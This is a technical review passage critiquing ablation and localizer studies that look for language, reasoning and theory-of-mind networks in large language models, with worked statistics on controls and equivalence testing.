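The main confound in these ablations is that a network may contain a few units whose removal severely damages any output. In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream carry values far larger than the rest, called massive activations, and setting them to zero can ruin the model's text. Removing one particular weight, called a super weight, can do the same. The universal attention head that Bair and colleagues found is a similar case.

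ChatGLM3's output suggests that something like this happened. Liu and colleagues gave it a news article to summarise and disabled ten networks one at a time. It still wrote a readable summary without the largest network, of 4,016 units. Without another, of 2,925 units, it kept repeating the number 12,000,000, and without a third, of 2,590 units, it stopped after two words. When they disabled about 17,000 units at random, 15% of the total, it wrote fluent English. This result comes from one article, but the damage depended more on which units were disabled than on how many.

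The AG News results fit the same explanation. GPT-2's ten networks have 366 members between them, but disabling all ten affected under 2% of the model, or at most 184 units. If these are the same ten networks, the average unit belongs to at least two of them. The four networks that did the most damage when disabled could therefore share a few vital units, which would also explain why disabling all ten was barely worse than disabling network 5. An experimenter could test this by disabling only the units that these four networks share and the other six lack. If accuracy on AG News fell as far as it did when whole networks were disabled, and accuracy on unrelated tasks also fell, the networks as a whole would have contributed little to the damage.

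Independent component analysis is also likely to pick out vital units of this kind, because the weights in A are on the same scale as the units' outputs. A unit whose output varies a hundred times more than its neighbours' will tend to have weights a hundred times larger, so it can pass the threshold in many networks. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) rescaled every neuron's activity to the same spread before using the method again in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*. The earlier paper doesn't describe this step.

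Ablating random units is too weak a control for this confound, even with seven times as many units. If GPT-2 had one vital unit, a random 15% of its units would exclude it 85% of the time. If it had five, the random set would exclude all of them 44% of the time. If the model broke down only when all five were removed, about one random set in 13,000 would break it. Liu and colleagues report one random score per dataset for GPT-2 and no table of random ablations for the other two models.

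Random units also come from all layers, while the networks lie mostly in the deeper ones, and many of the random units are probably less active. The control therefore shows that GPT-2 can lose many ordinary units with little harm, but not that the networks matter because their members work together. A stronger control would use many sets of units matched to the networks in layer and activity, regardless of which network the units belong to. Mean ablation would also help. If a score collapsed under zero ablation but recovered under mean ablation, the important units would probably be ones that supply a large, nearly constant value.

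### Modules without overlap

Independent component analysis lets a unit belong to several networks. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns every neuron to exactly one module. The method groups neurons and texts at the same time, pairing each module with a group of texts. Its algorithm starts from a rough clustering and moves each neuron, then each text, to the group that most improves a score. The score multiplies how active the neurons are on their own module's texts by how balanced the modules are in size. The algorithm stops when no move improves the score.

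Yu and colleagues tested the modules in three Qwen2.5 models by trying to predict a text's category from each module's average activity. Guessing among the seven categories, which included coding, maths, translation and writing, would be right about 14% of the time. With 20 modules in the 7B model, a simple classifier was right 81.8% of the time. It was still right 79.3% of the time when K-means, an ordinary clustering method, formed the modules. The activity of groups of neurons therefore predicts a text's category well, however the neurons are grouped.

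Yu and colleagues' method would return separate modules for any model, so finding them doesn't show that the model is made of separate modules. The method measures each neuron's activity relative to that neuron's own average. A neuron that is equally active on every text therefore shows no preference, but the method still assigns it to a module, so a general network would end up scattered among the specialized ones. Yu and colleagues also found that a programming module that appeared when the method was set to find ten modules split into more specialized ones, such as debugging and system software, when it was set to find twenty. The algorithm had to split something, but the meaningful division is some evidence that the neurons do differ in this way. None of the main experiments disables a module, so they show which neurons are active but not which ones the model needs.

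### Pruning as a test of the networks

Pruning permanently removes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. It can also indirectly test whether a unit's membership in a network matters. If the units in a network work together, a pruning method that preserves networks should damage the model less than one that evaluates each neuron separately.

For their pruning method, Liu and colleagues looked for networks within each layer separately, this time among the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. They used 3,200 encyclopedia texts in batches of 40, extracted 128 networks from each batch, and combined them to decide which neurons to keep. They compared the result with several other methods, including FLAP, which ranks parts of the model by how much their activity fluctuates. The averages below cover six tests of common sense and school science, with FLAP's usual correction term left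 out of both methods:

| Model | Share removed | Intact | Networks preserved | FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 20% | 59.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 59.2% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 20% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 30% | 58.7% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

Preserving networks helped by 1.4 points in one of the four cases, made almost no difference in two and did worse in the other. On these averages, knowing which neurons are active together adds little to knowing which fluctuate most. The method also pools thousands of networks before removing anything, so even a clear improvement would not have shown what any single network does.

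## The language network: units that respond to sentences

Liu and colleagues grouped units by their activity and then had to work out what each group was for. With a localizer, the experimenter first picks an ability and then looks for units that respond to it. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models the stimuli that neuroscientists use to find the language network in people.

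### The localizer

The stimuli are 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, such as "momp" and "detlerence". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every stimulus through the model and record the output of each transformer block at the last token. Each coordinate of each output is a unit. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units.
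2. For each unit, compute a test statistic, Welch's *t*.
3. Rank the units by *t*.
4. Keep the top share. In the LLaMA model, the top 1% is 1,310 units.

The statistic divides the difference between a unit's two averages by the uncertainty of that difference:

t = (sentence average − non-word average) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the unit's standard deviations on sentences and on non-words. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.9 on non-words, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. Its *t* is 5.4. A second unit's averages differ by 3.0, ten times as much, but its standard deviation is 10 on both, so its *t* is only 3.3. A unit with a small but consistent difference can therefore rank above one with a larger but more variable difference.

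The procedure returns 1% of the units in any model, even one without a language network. The sentences and non-word strings also differ in more than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut each stimulus to at most 12 tokens, and made-up words usually take several tokens each, so many of the non-word strings probably end after a few words, some mid-word. Sentences are also far more predictable than strings of non-words. A unit that tracked predictability would get a high *t*, and a model might need that unit to process any text.

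### Disabling the units

AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled the language units in ten of the 18 models: two versions of GPT-2, two of Gemma, three of LLaMA, and one each of Mistral, Falcon and Phi. They disabled the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of units, and compared each result with the average for three random sets of the same size. The table gives average scores across the ten models:

| Benchmark | Content | Intact | Random 1% disabled | Language 1% disabled |
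|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 30 tests of syntax | 80.8% | 78.0% | 34.4% |
| BLiMP | 67 sets of minimal pairs on syntax, word forms and meaning | 82.7% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| GLUE | 8 tasks of broader language understanding | 56.5% | 54.0% | 41.3% |

Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP. Disabling the language units removed 73% of the models' accuracy above that level, compared with 6% for random units. Even a smaller ablation, of 0.125% of the units, lowered the average of the three benchmarks from 73.3% to 61.0%, while disabling random sets of that size barely changed it.

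Within GLUE, scores for judging grammar and sentiment fell much further than scores on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tests also rely on other units. But five of the ten intact models average below 51% on GLUE, so some of them may already have been close to guessing on the inference tests.

The models also stopped writing sensible text. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the phrase correctly when randomly chosen units were disabled instead.

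Bair and colleagues also saw this kind of repetition when they disabled a universal attention head, as did Liu and colleagues when they disabled certain networks in ChatGLM3. The language units could likewise include a few that all text depends on, such as coordinates with massive activations. A block's output is the residual stream itself, so overwriting one coordinate also erases what earlier blocks added to it.

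One of the random controls may show this problem. In Gemma-2B, disabling a random 0.5% of units lowered the average score by 0.8 points, but disabling a random 1% lowered it by 9.5 points. We would expect about that average if disabling one of the three random sets had cut the score to 41% and disabling the other two had no effect. Disabling the language units cut it to 38%. Separate scores for the three sets would show whether disabling one of them did almost as much damage as disabling the language network.

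The random units come from all layers, as in Liu and colleagues' study, whereas the language units cluster in some layers. If all 1,310 language units in the LLaMA model lay in four blocks, disabling them would overwrite 8% of the residual stream in those blocks, compared with 1% for a random set. AlKhamissi and colleagues also don't state what value they write into a disabled unit, so zero ablation may account for part of the damage.

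### Fewer than 100 units, or 1%?

In *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), a news item from EPFL, the lead author's university in Switzerland, AlKhamissi says that the vital units probably number fewer than 100, or about 1% of the total. Those two figures don't match, because 1% of a model's units is between 368 (Gemma-2B) and 2,048 (LLaMA-2-13B) across the ten models.

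Four of the ablations did involve fewer than 100 units, all in the three smallest models:

| Model | Units disabled | Share of the model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 46 | 0.125% | 69.7% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 92 | 0.25% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT2-Large | 57 | 0.125% | 69.2% | 61.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 96 | 0.125% | 71.0% | 68.9% |

Removing fewer than 100 units can severely impair Gemma-2B, but this isn't true of language models in general. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only 1.6 points when 163 units were removed and 21.2 points when 1,310 were.

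### The case for selectivity

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that the units are selective for language, based partly on how they respond to other kinds of input. They recorded the units' activity on new sentences, scrambled sentences, sentences with made-up content words but real grammar, and scrambled versions of those. The human language network responds most to the ordinary sentences, least to the scrambled made-up words, and at a level in between to the other two. The models' language units followed the same pattern, while random units did not. The language units also responded more to sentences than to equations, C++ code or random characters.

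AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words, so part of this pattern is expected. Beyond that, they found that the difference holds for new stimuli, and that real words and real grammar each raise the response.

The second part of their case is a comparison with brain recordings. They trained a regression to predict activity in the human language network from a model's units, then tested it on new sentences. One dataset came from five people reading 1,000 short sentences, and the other from two experiments in which people read passages on a range of topics. Small sets of language units predicted the recordings better than random sets did, but the advantage was significant only up to 0.25% of units in the first dataset and up to 0.0625% in the second. At 1%, the share that produced the largest drops in benchmark scores, it was significant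 in neither (p = 0.46 and p = 0.08). Larger random sets may contain enough information to predict the recordings equally well. The comparison also covers only the brain's language network, so it can't show whether the units would predict the multiple demand network less well.

Selective activity is only modest evidence that a model needs the units for language alone. Suppose a unit has a value of 0.9 on sentences and 0.3 on equations. It responds more strongly to sentences, but later layers may still use the 0.3 to get a sum right. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could tell sums from ordinary language with 100% accuracy using the activity in any layer of Gemma-2-9b-it. It was equally accurate at separating general text from questions with numerical answers, although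 both are language. They conclude that showing that two abilities are separate requires an intervention that harms one and spares the other.

### Mixed results for reasoning and social networks

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts of the multiple demand and theory of mind networks in ten models trained to follow instructions. Their reasoning localizer contrasts 100 sums using numbers from 100 to 200 with 100 sums using numbers from 1 to 20. Their social localizer contrasts ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text.

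They disabled the top 1% of reasoning units and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems with four answer options each. For the top 1% of social units, they used ToMi, which has short stories about people and objects that someone moves, and questions with two answer options. In a false-belief question, a character was away when the object moved, so the model has to infer that the character thinks it is still in the old place.

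| Model | MATH: intact | Reasoning units disabled | Random units disabled | ToMi false belief: intact | Social units disabled | Random units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
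| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 34.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

On MATH, disabling the reasoning units clearly hurt the first three models more than disabling random units. A multiple demand network should matter more as problems get harder, and AlKhamissi and colleagues see that pattern in these three models. The raw scores fit the pattern poorly; Phi, for example, lost 14.0 points on the easiest problems and 4.6 on the hardest. But the intact Phi scored much closer to chance on the hardest problems, and disabling the units removed 66% of its above-chance accuracy there, compared with 51% on the easiest. Falcon and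 LLaMA-2-7B were so close to guessing when intact that their results mean little.

On ToMi, disabling the social units lowered the false-belief scores of four models (LLaMA-2-13B, Gemma, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral) by 14 to 16 points, while disabling random units lowered them by 4 to 10 points. Scores on true-belief questions, where the character saw the object being moved, changed by less than 4 points. This looks like a reduced ability to track beliefs, but the models could also have become more likely to name the object's current location. With 2% of its units disabled, Mistral scored 40% on false-belief questions, worse than guessing, while its true-belief score rose from 66% to 72%.

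In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units hurt performance on ToMi far more than ablating social units did. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test the reasoning units on ToMi or the social units on MATH, so even the positive cases can't establish a double dissociation. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) later added a second control, the least active units.

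### Language as the medium of every test

AlKhamissi and colleagues did not run MATH or ToMi after disabling the language units. Their public statements about what would happen differ, and neither is based on a measurement of a non-language task. In the EPFL news item, Martin Schrimpf, who heads one of the labs involved, says that a model without these units could probably still do everything else well, though they hadn't tested this. In the paper, he and his colleagues write that the model can no longer understand sentences and so can't do any task given in words. They conclude that the separation between language and reasoning seen in the brain is not evident in language models.

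Both could be partly right. People with severe aphasia can do written sums because they can take them in without using language. A language model receives word problems, exam questions and stories as sentences, so losing a true language network could lower its scores on all of them. These tests alone couldn't distinguish that from losing a general network. But the scores don't always collapse. Han and colleagues used minimal pairs to find language neurons, and disabling them reduced performance on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5%.

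Tests that use as little English as possible would separate the two readings:

| Test after the ablation | If the units serve language | If the units serve everything |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the grammatical sentence | Falls | Falls |
| Solve a maths word problem | Falls | Falls |
| Complete "86 + 15 =" | Holds | Falls |
| Predict the output of code with meaningless variable names | Holds | Falls |

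The experimenter should score the sum by comparing the probabilities of 101 and 102, because a model that generates gibberish may still assign the right number a higher probability. AlKhamissi and colleagues already score their language benchmarks this way, so garbled output doesn't explain the drops in those scores. The model must still process the question, however, so this method helps most when the question is in symbols.

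If a model could still do sums and handle code with its language units disabled, the damage couldn't be general. If it couldn't, the language units might support every task, or sums might be easily disrupted by any damage. Experimenters would then need a double dissociation, with a second set of units that matters more for sums and less for grammar than the language units do. In the EPFL news item, AlKhamissi proposes instead disabling the language units in a model that also accepts images and asking it to identify objects. That would help only if the instructions and answers didn't depend on language.

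Suitable materials for the sums already exist. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested five models on the same kind of sum written in symbols ("2 * 1 + 3 =") and in words, on spelling out the sum without solving it, and on several grammar tasks. They scored only the first token of each answer. The similarity between circuits, which were made of connections between heads and blocks, depended mainly on whether the tasks belonged to the same domain (language or arithmetic), not on whether they shared a vocabulary.

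This suggests that arithmetic and grammar can depend on different parts of a language model, but it doesn't test AlKhamissi and colleagues' units. Kisako and colleagues kept one task's circuit and gave all other connections the values they take on an altered version of the input. For arithmetic, the altered input was still a sum, so any machinery for reading text in general would have kept working outside the circuit. A direct test of the language units would be to disable the top 1% of units ranked by the localizer and score the model on the same sums, written in symbols.

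## Theory of mind and arithmetic: localizers that hit the wrong task

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their reasoning units only on maths and their social units only on stories about beliefs. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi, Ghosh and Schrimpf tested arithmetic units on social reasoning too. Ablating these units harmed social reasoning more than ablating units from the social localizer did. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues used far more stimuli in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) and found some evidence for a social network, but their results do not rule out general damage to the model.

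### Arithmetic units and social stories

Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images. The models have 3 to 90 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in the earlier study had 13 billion. They used the same localizers as the earlier study, which compare ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories, and 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. They averaged each unit's activity over all the tokens of a stimulus and ranked the units by *t*.

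They then zeroed either the top-ranked 1% of units, the bottom-ranked 1%, or a random 1%, which they redrew 15 times for each model. The bottom-ranked units were a second control because the researchers considered them the least active in the task.

The social tests were ToMi and two harder benchmarks, OpenToM and FanToM. OpenToM has longer stories about characters with personalities and intentions. FanToM has conversations that people join and leave, so they miss part of what the others say. The maths tests were MATH for the language models and two benchmarks with images for the vision-language models.

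Disabling the top units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling the controls. On MATH, disabling the bottom units lowered scores the most, significantly more than disabling the top or random units. On all three social tests, disabling the top arithmetic units lowered scores more than disabling the top social units.

The comparison with the controls averages over models, so it can hide exceptions. With 11 models, a difference is significant in a paired *t*-test only if its average is at least 0.67 times its standard deviation across models. With five models, the threshold is 1.24. The choice of models may matter too. AlKhamissi and colleagues had found that disabling social units did more harm than disabling random ones in four models, but the new set includes only one of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B. It also includes only one of the three models with clear reasoning units, Phi-3.5-Mini.

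### Least-active units as a control

The harm from the bottom units is surprising only if those units are idle, and the ranking doesn't select idle units. A unit lands at the bottom when its *t* is strongly negative, which means that its value is reliably lower on hard sums than on easy ones. The coordinates of a block's output can be positive or negative, and later layers can use either, so a lower value doesn't mean less activity. Four invented units show the problem, with 100 sums of each kind:

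| Unit | Average on hard sums | Average on easy sums | Standard deviation | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| b | −5.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.5 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| d | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Unit b would be in the bottom group, although it is further from zero on hard sums than on easy ones and distinguishes them almost as well as unit a does. If many bottom units are like b, they are a second set of units that respond to the contrast, and there is no reason to expect losing them to be harmless.

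Tsvilodub and colleagues define their "least active" control differently, as the units whose *t* is closest to zero. They rank units for the network by the absolute value of *t*. Unit b would therefore be a control in one study and part of the network in the other.

Their control also has a weakness, because units c and d both qualify for it. Setting unit c to zero changes almost nothing, so a control made of such units is too easy to beat. Setting unit d to zero removes a large constant value that the whole model may depend on, as with the massive activations discussed earlier, so a control that includes it may damage the model too much. A fairer control would match each disabled unit with another from the same layer that has a similar typical activation size but doesn't respond to the contrast.

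### What the arithmetic localizer may have found

The MATH results count against one explanation for the cross-test, that the arithmetic localizer found a general network for demanding tasks, like the multiple demand network in the brain. Losing such a network should lower scores on social tests, because keeping track of who believes what in a long conversation is demanding. But it should also lower scores on competition maths, and disabling the units the localizer selected harmed MATH no more than disabling random ones. A floor effect is unlikely to explain this in every model, since the intact Qwen2.5-7B scored well above chance on MATH in the earlier study.

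The localizer may instead have missed arithmetic because it compares hard sums with easy sums. Anything that both kinds of sum need cancels out, so a unit that helps equally with 7 + 12 and 153 + 128 gets a *t* near zero. The remaining difference could reflect the size of the numbers or the length of the text, since larger numbers take more digits or words. It may not reflect difficulty, because a model with 70 billion parameters can probably do both sums easily. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by using minimal pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", which are equally long and about equally hard.

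The other side of the cross-test is the social localizer, which may simply be poor. With *n* stimuli of each kind, a unit whose averages differ by *d* standard deviations has an expected *t* of about:

*d* × √(*n*/2)

If a unit's average responses to the two kinds of story differ by half a standard deviation, its expected t-value is 1.1 with ten stories of each kind and 3.5 with 100. If no unit responded to the contrast, noise alone would still put the top 1% of units above about 2.6 with ten stories and 2.3 with 100. A unit with a real difference of half a standard deviation would pass that cut-off about 10% of the time with ten stories and 88% of the time with 100. Ten stories are enough to find the theory of mind network in a person, but each measurement in a brain scan averages over a great many neurons.

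*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Its model's training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, much as they do in the brain. Units selective for false-belief questions responded more strongly to them by only 0.15 standard deviations, while units selective for maths responded more strongly to maths questions than to stories by 0.54. With ten stories of each kind, a difference of 0.15 would give an expected *t* of only 0.3.

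Another problem is that the false-belief stories are about people and the false-photograph stories are not, so a unit that responds to names and pronouns could rank high without contributing to reasoning about beliefs.

A flawed arithmetic contrast and a noisy social localizer explain the results better than a general demand network does. These flaws would make the top units in both sets close to arbitrary, which fits the finding that ablating them did no more harm than ablating the controls. Ablating the arithmetic units would then have hurt performance on social tests more than ablating the social units for some incidental reason, such as which layers the units lie in. Jamaa and colleagues report this cross-test as a comparison between the two localizers. Comparing the arithmetic units with random units on the same stories would show whether ablating the arithmetic units does any particular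 harm. They also didn't test the social units on maths, or either set on grammar or general knowledge.

They propose broader localizers. For arithmetic, they would add multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they would add 48 stories about people in physical or emotional pain, paired with versions that leave the pain out, and keep only the units that respond to both contrasts.

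### Theory of mind and implied meaning

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether language models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). In one story, a couple are stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding, and the man says, "Great, we'll be early." To recognize the irony, a reader has to work out what he believes and intends.

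They began with benchmark scores from 48 models on 22 theory of mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Across models, average scores in the two areas correlated at 0.68. Epoch AI found the same median correlation between benchmarks from different categories, so a general factor could produce this result without any special link between theory of mind and pragmatics.

Their next analysis predicted accuracy from each model's family, size and training. They expected that it would then make no difference whether a dataset tested theory of mind or pragmatics, and they found no credible difference (−0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.67). These estimates are in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression:

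log-odds = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to log-odds of ln(4), or 1.39. If models scored 80% in one area, the interval would allow a score anywhere from 66% to 89% in the other, so it can't rule out a large difference. Even equal scores would show only that the two sets of tests are about equally hard.

A third analysis did more to account for the general factor. It used regressions to predict each model's pragmatics scores from its size and type, plus either its theory of mind scores or its language scores. The regression with theory of mind scores predicted held-out results clearly better than the one with language scores. The difference was 16.1 points of log predictive density, which measures how much probability a regression gives to results it wasn't fitted to.

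This shows that pragmatics scores follow theory of mind scores more closely than they follow language scores. But the language score comes from only two datasets: BLiMP, which tests grammar with minimal pairs, and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. An average over 22 datasets is probably a better measure of a model's general level than an average over two, whatever the datasets test. If scores on maths or general knowledge predicted pragmatics equally well, we could not conclude anything specific about social reasoning from the result.

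### Fourteen hundred new stimuli

For their ablations, Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 stimuli for each of 14 conditions, modelled on materials that had located the theory of mind network in human brains. The conditions form four suites:

| Suite | Theory of mind needed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; desires | Outdated pictures and signs; descriptions of people; descriptions of things; mechanical causes |
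| CommunicativeIntent | Deceptive or ironic remarks | Literal or irrelevant remarks |
| GameBeliefs | What a player in a money game believes | What the player ends up with |
| MoralIntent | Knowingly harming someone | Accidentally harming oneself |

The new controls address the problem with people and photographs. LatentBeliefs includes descriptions of people who hold no relevant belief, so a unit that merely responds to people shows a smaller difference between conditions. GameBeliefs goes further by using the same story in both conditions. In one example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The theory of mind question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he will now have.

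The researchers built eight localizers from these suites. Four use one suite each, and a fifth pools all four. The other three are stricter. They compare every theory of mind condition with every control (eight comparisons in LatentBeliefs) and score each unit by its lowest *t*. A unit with a *t* of 9 against outdated pictures but 0.5 against descriptions of people would score 0.5 and be excluded. Each localizer kept only units with a statistically significant response, up to 1% of the model.

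These localizers are more reliable than one built from ten stories could be. The researchers chose units using 90% of the stimuli and tested them on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. Units from the simple localizers responded significantly to the contrast in at least eight of the ten repetitions, and units from the stricter localizers with available results did so in five to seven.

### Disabling the social units

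Tsvilodub and colleagues set the selected units to zero in 20 models and tested each model on the 19 to 24 theory of mind and pragmatics datasets where the intact model did better than chance. They also ran BLiMP and SNLI. If theory of mind and pragmatics share a network, disabling it should lower scores in both areas, by more than disabling control units does, and leave language unharmed. The table gives averages over all models and localizers in log-odds, where positive numbers are falls in accuracy:

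| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind scores fall | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| They fall more than with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
| Pragmatics scores fall | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| They fall more than with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Language scores do not fall | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | No credible fall |
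| Pragmatics scores fall more than language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

For a model that starts at 80%, a fall of 0.25 takes accuracy to about 76%. If disabling the social units causes a fall 0.06 larger than disabling the control units does, then disabling the control units must itself cause a fall of about 0.19. Disabling social units instead of control units therefore lowers accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

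The eight localizers also gave very different results:

| Localizer | Fall in theory of mind | Fall beyond control units | Fall in language (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| LatentBeliefs, strict | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
| All four suites | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.40) |
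| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
| CommunicativeIntent | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.33) |

Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that only the first three did credibly more harm to theory of mind than their control units. Without GameBeliefs, the average advantage over the control units shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.01, and the advantage on pragmatics shrinks by about as much. GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose units credibly lowered language scores when disabled.

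The falls in language and theory of mind rank the localizers in the same order and correlate at 0.98. We would expect this if the eight sets differed mainly in how much general damage they cause. The correlation doesn't prove it, because the sets share stimuli and each language estimate is uncertain. Some social units might also help with SNLI, whose sentences often describe people doing things. But no localizer in the table greatly harms theory of mind while clearly leaving language unaffected.

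CommunicativeIntent is the most puzzling case, because a localizer based on irony and deception should find the units that matter most for pragmatics. Disabling the units from its strict version harmed pragmatics credibly less than disabling the control units (−0.13, from −0.26 to −0.01). This may be because the researchers recorded activity at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to classify the remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The correct answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" in the theory of mind conditions and never in the controls, so the localizer could have picked units that prepare the answer word rather than interpret the remark. Its units lie mostly in the last layers, where we would expect that preparation to happen.

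GameBeliefs may have a similar flaw. The question about Ben's belief calls for a statement about Nora's intentions, while the control question calls for a sum of money. Some of the units it selects might therefore respond to whether the answer will be a number.

### No significant fall is not the same as no fall

The claim that these units serve social reasoning depends on the language scores. If those scores stayed steady while theory of mind and pragmatics scores fell, general damage would be a poor explanation. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible fall in language, but the interval for the fall runs from −0.10 to 0.35. For a model that starts at 80%, that is anything from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 6.2. The interval for theory of mind, 0.14 to 0.35, lies entirely within the one for language. The data are therefore compatible with no loss in language or with a loss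 as large as the one in theory of mind.

A significance test checks whether the data rule out a fall of zero. The data may not rule it out because the fall is tiny or because the measurement is imprecise, and a very small experiment will almost always fail to find a significant fall. The language measurement is imprecise. Its interval is more than twice as wide as the other two, probably because language has two datasets and the other areas have about 20 between them.

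The estimate suggests some harm. If the uncertainty around 0.13 follows a bell curve, there is about an 87% chance that language scores fell at all.

An equivalence test would ask whether the data rule out a fall large enough to matter. It has three steps:

1. Before the experiment, choose the largest change that would still count as sparing the ability. One choice is half the expected fall in theory of mind. With a fall of 0.25, the margin is 0.125, or about two percentage points for a model at 80%.
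2. Disable the units and calculate an interval for the change in language scores.
3. Conclude that language was spared only if the whole interval lies between −0.125 and 0.125.

The reported interval fails this test because it extends to 0.35. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the probability that the true change lies within the margin is about 47%.

More data could settle the matter. Even if the true change were zero, the interval would have to shrink to a little over half its present width to fit inside the margin. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so this would take more than three times as much data, or about seven language datasets instead of two. If the true fall is 0.13, no amount of data would bring the interval inside the margin, but more data would show that the units do contribute to language or that the damage is partly general.

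The fall in pragmatics was credible and the fall in language was not, but that alone does not show that pragmatics suffered more. The last prediction in the table compares the two falls directly, and its interval includes zero. The probability that pragmatics fell more, as expected, is about 92%, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call mild evidence. A stricter comparison would also subtract the control units' effect on each area, because pragmatics may be easier to disrupt than grammar.

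### Boxes without minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models further tests that don't require theory of mind. In the entity-tracking test, a text lists what several numbered boxes contain, and the model must complete a statement about one of them. Two other tests use analogies between words and between stories.

For most localizers, including GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, disabling the social units lowered scores on entity tracking more than on any other task. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. The researchers suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may depend partly on shared mechanisms for tracking entities. This is plausible for false-belief stories, where the reader might have to remember that Tom left his keys in the bowl and Mia moved them to the drawer. If so, these localizers found a network that supports social reasoning but isn't specific to it.

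The large fall on the box test may partly reflect a lower chance level. The test has one answer option per box, so guessing among seven boxes is right 14% of the time, and scores can fall further than on a story question with two options. It would be fairer to compare the share of above-chance accuracy lost on each test. The weaker effect on analogies is some evidence that the damage is not equal across all abilities, though analogies may also be harder to disrupt.

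### Why the two studies disagree

Jamaa and colleagues found no advantage for social units over controls, while Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small one. Their methods differ in almost every step:

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Social stimuli | 10 stories against 10 | 100 in each of 14 conditions |
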